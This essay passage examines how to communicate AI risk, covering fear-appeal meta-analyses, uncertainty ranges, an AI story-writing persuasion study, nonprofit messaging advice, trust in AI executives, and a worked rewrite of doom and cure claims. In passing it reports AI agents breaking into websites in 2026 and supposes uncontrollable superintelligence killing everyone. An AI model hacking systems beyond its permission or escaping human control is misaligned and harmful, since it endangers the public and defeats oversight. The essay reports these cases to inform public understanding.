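*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. In each experiment, some people saw a message that stressed a danger, and others saw a less frightening message or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what they recommended by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would score higher about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

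The average effect was 0.43 when the message included an "efficacy statement" and 0.21 when it didn't. An efficacy statement is an assurance that people can do what the message recommends, or that doing it will work. The average was also 0.43 for messages that recommended a single act, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for those about repeated acts, such as exercising. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences among the studies may explain the gaps.

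In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages were no more effective than moderately frightening ones. An advocate who has already persuaded people that AI could cause a disaster may therefore gain little by describing the disaster more vividly.

Researchers have argued about fear appeals for decades, and some still think they seldom work. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message that backfired on average, but individual messages can. In an experiment described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Evidence on behaviour is thinner than evidence on attitudes. Of the 54 articles in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one measured what people did, and the fear appeal made no difference to how many had a tetanus vaccination. According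 to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Tannenbaum's co-author Dolores Albarracín advised against relying on fear alone and thought teaching people useful skills would usually work better.

Most of these studies were about health, where people can often protect themselves. Somebody who fears tetanus can get vaccinated, but individuals have no similar protection against a swarm of AI agents. The remedies for the largest AI risks are laws, treaties and company rules, which need many people to agree. Communicators can honestly tell readers that they are able to write to their representative, but can't promise that doing so will make them safer.

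Climate change is a closer comparison, because one household's emissions hardly matter either. The 2015 analysis had only 13 samples on the environment and society, with an average effect of 0.24 and a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.45. So frightening messages about AI probably have some effect on attitudes, as the experiments with news articles also found, but the size of that effect is unknown. However, climate scientists can support their warnings with long temperature records, but nobody has data on how often superintelligence gets out of control.

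An effective message can be false. A frightening advertisement for a useless remedy might be as effective in these experiments as one for a vaccine.

### Giving a number and a range

Speakers often worry that the public will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In one experiment, everyone read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

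Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vaguer statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in its source by 0.21. In a further test on the *BBC News* website, 1,531 readers trusted an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" as much as the figure without a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results with COVID-19 statistics and more than 10,000 people.

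It also seems best to give a central estimate as well as the range. In one experiment, readers trusted the number less when they saw only that unemployment had dropped by between 17,000 and 215,000, but not when they also saw the central estimate of 116,000.

These findings apply less directly to forecasts about AI, because all the numbers described the present or the past, and statisticians could calculate their ranges from surveys of known size. A range of 1 to 50 per cent for the risk of extinction has no such basis and mostly reflects disagreement between people. If a writer presents it like an unemployment figure, readers may think that somebody has measured it. A number is still better than a word like "likely", which people interpret very differently, but it should come with the name of whoever made the estimate and an explanation of how they arrived at it.

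### Writing yourself into the future

Statistics can fail to move people, so Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan tried making a risk personal. *The As-If Machine* describes the AI system they built, which asks people about their lives and writes the opening of a story in which some event affects them. The person continues the story for about six minutes. Whenever they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

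The first experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about American science funding. People in the main group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to training grants. One comparison group read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 participants, used the same design for a cyberattack on satellites. The table shows how much higher the main group scored, in standard deviations.

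| Outcome | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding feels close to one's own life | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Satellite security feels close to one's own life | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10, possibly by chance |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Both topics came to feel closer to people by about the same amount, but only satellite security gained much support. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. People who knew little about science funding became more supportive, while the views of those who knew more hardly changed.

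Detail also caused problems here. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason participants gave for why the science story worked, and also for why it didn't. One person found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy.

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could use such a system to make an invented risk feel personal. They hope people are harder to manipulate when they write the story themselves, and they told participants the general scenario beforehand. But whoever runs the system chooses the scenario and how hard the AI steers, and could leave out that warning. The researchers measured closeness by asking whether people could imagine the event and saw its relevance, not how likely they thought it was. If writing about a satellite attack also made people think one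 was more likely, the system would have misled them, because they had learned nothing about the odds. A further experiment could easily check this and also test hopeful futures, since both scenarios in this study were bad.

### Reassurance can mislead too

In May 2026, the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit, published the methods behind its advice on messages about AI. It interviewed 100 people, held six discussion groups and ran three survey experiments with 7,867 people. In the experiments, people read one of several short messages, or none, and then answered questions about AI.

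The messages had small effects. Agreement that biased AI causes harm rose by 6.5 per cent with a message that described AI as "echoing" the interests of powerful people, and by 1.75 per cent with a version that mentioned social bias but not power. Belief that AI doesn't need humans fell by roughly 4 to 6 per cent with messages about the people who choose the data, design the software and interpret the results. The surveys also measured support for rules such as independent audits, but the published results don't report any effect on that support.

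The FrameWorks Institute wants advocates to present AI as a matter of social justice, and it advises them on both what to say and what to leave out. In its March brief, it recommends telling people that AI has no awareness, partly because this pushes their "existential fears" into the background. In discussion groups, people who had thought AI might take over seemed reassured.

That reassurance may not be justified. An AI system doesn't need awareness to break into a website, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026. The claim that people take part in every stage of what AI does was more accurate in March 2023, when the surveys ended. A message can contain only true statements and still mislead readers, in this case by making the danger seem too small.

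### Who is speaking?

Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that frightening messages work better when they come from someone with no interest in the outcome, but too few studies described the source for them to test this. A few experiments in their collection varied the source's credibility. In a Japanese experiment from 1975, a credible source made a frightening message much more effective, whether or not it also told people what they could do. A later experiment found a slight difference in the other direction.

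Few Americans have much trust in the people who run AI companies, and some politicians have lost patience with them. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported on 24 October that lawmakers were tired of hearing executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that nobody could trust billionaires to make decisions about safety. Another Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, had written to Dario Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary".

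Many suspected a financial motive. In September, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans who dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab. Officials also wondered whether the companies published awkward news on Friday evenings to protect their upcoming share sales, or whether their staff didn't understand Washington. Anthropic, for example, told the government on 8 October about safety incidents that had affected government websites, then published a post about them on a Friday evening. Amodei had met Trump in late September without mentioning the incidents, and one official told Curi that the company was "hiding the ball". Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

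AI executives can promise prosperity and warn of catastrophe without contradicting themselves, just as a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation will probably cure them but might kill them. But a good surgeon also says how often each happens, and AI executives rarely do. Curi concludes that the executives should "do less". That would make them less annoying, but it would also leave the public less informed, because company insiders see unreleased models and records of what went wrong in tests. Outsiders learned of several of the 2026 hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them.

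Insiders are more reliable on some questions than on others. An alignment researcher who reports that their company has no plan for controlling superintelligence is describing their own work. Their estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on how governments, rival companies and armies behave, which they can predict no better than many outsiders. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job building it. Listeners can give more weight to a warning when the speaker gives something up to make it, as Jacob Coxon did with his shares. Better still, companies can let independent evaluators check the evidence, so that the speaker's motives matter less.

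### Two claims, rewritten

Suppose an executive says in one interview that AI will kill us all within ten years, and in another that it will cure cancer in the same period. To turn these slogans into forecasts, the executive first has to break them into steps. The figures below are invented, and each assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| | "AI will kill us all" | "AI will cure cancer" |
|---|---|---|
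| By the end of 2031, companies build AI that outperforms the best scientists | 60% | 60% |
| What the AI does next | Nobody can reliably control it: 40% | It speeds up cancer research about tenfold: 50% |
| By the end of 2036 | It kills everyone: 40% | Treatments that cure most cancers reach patients: 40% |
| Whole story | About 10% | About 12% |

Both claims depend on powerful AI being developed, so that step must have the same probability in both interviews. An executive who sounds certain of powerful AI when talking to investors can't treat it as a remote possibility when talking to regulators. Each total counts only outcomes that come through powerful AI, but criminals might use a weaker AI to make a deadly virus, and ordinary research might cure most cancers without much help from AI. The executive may therefore want to raise both figures slightly.

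The alarming claim could then read:

> The head of an AI company puts the chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036 at about 10 per cent, and considers anything from 2 to 25 per cent reasonable. Many experts reject this personal judgment, which assumes that companies will soon build AI more capable than the best scientists and that nobody will learn to control it. Congress could require independent tests of the most powerful systems, which might reduce the risk but would not remove it. Voters can ask their representatives whether they would support such a law.

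And the rosy one:

> The head of an AI company puts the chance that AI will lead to cures for most cancers by the end of 2036 at about 12 per cent, and thinks that anything from 3 to 30 per cent is reasonable. This is a personal judgment by someone who would profit from it. It assumes that companies soon build AI more capable than the best scientists, that laboratories can keep up with its ideas, and that the treatments pass clinical trials. Governments could help by paying for more trials. Nobody should put off screening or treatment in the hope of a cure.

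Both versions are duller than the originals, and fewer people would share them. A headline has no room for the assumptions, but it can still include the number, the date and who made the estimate.
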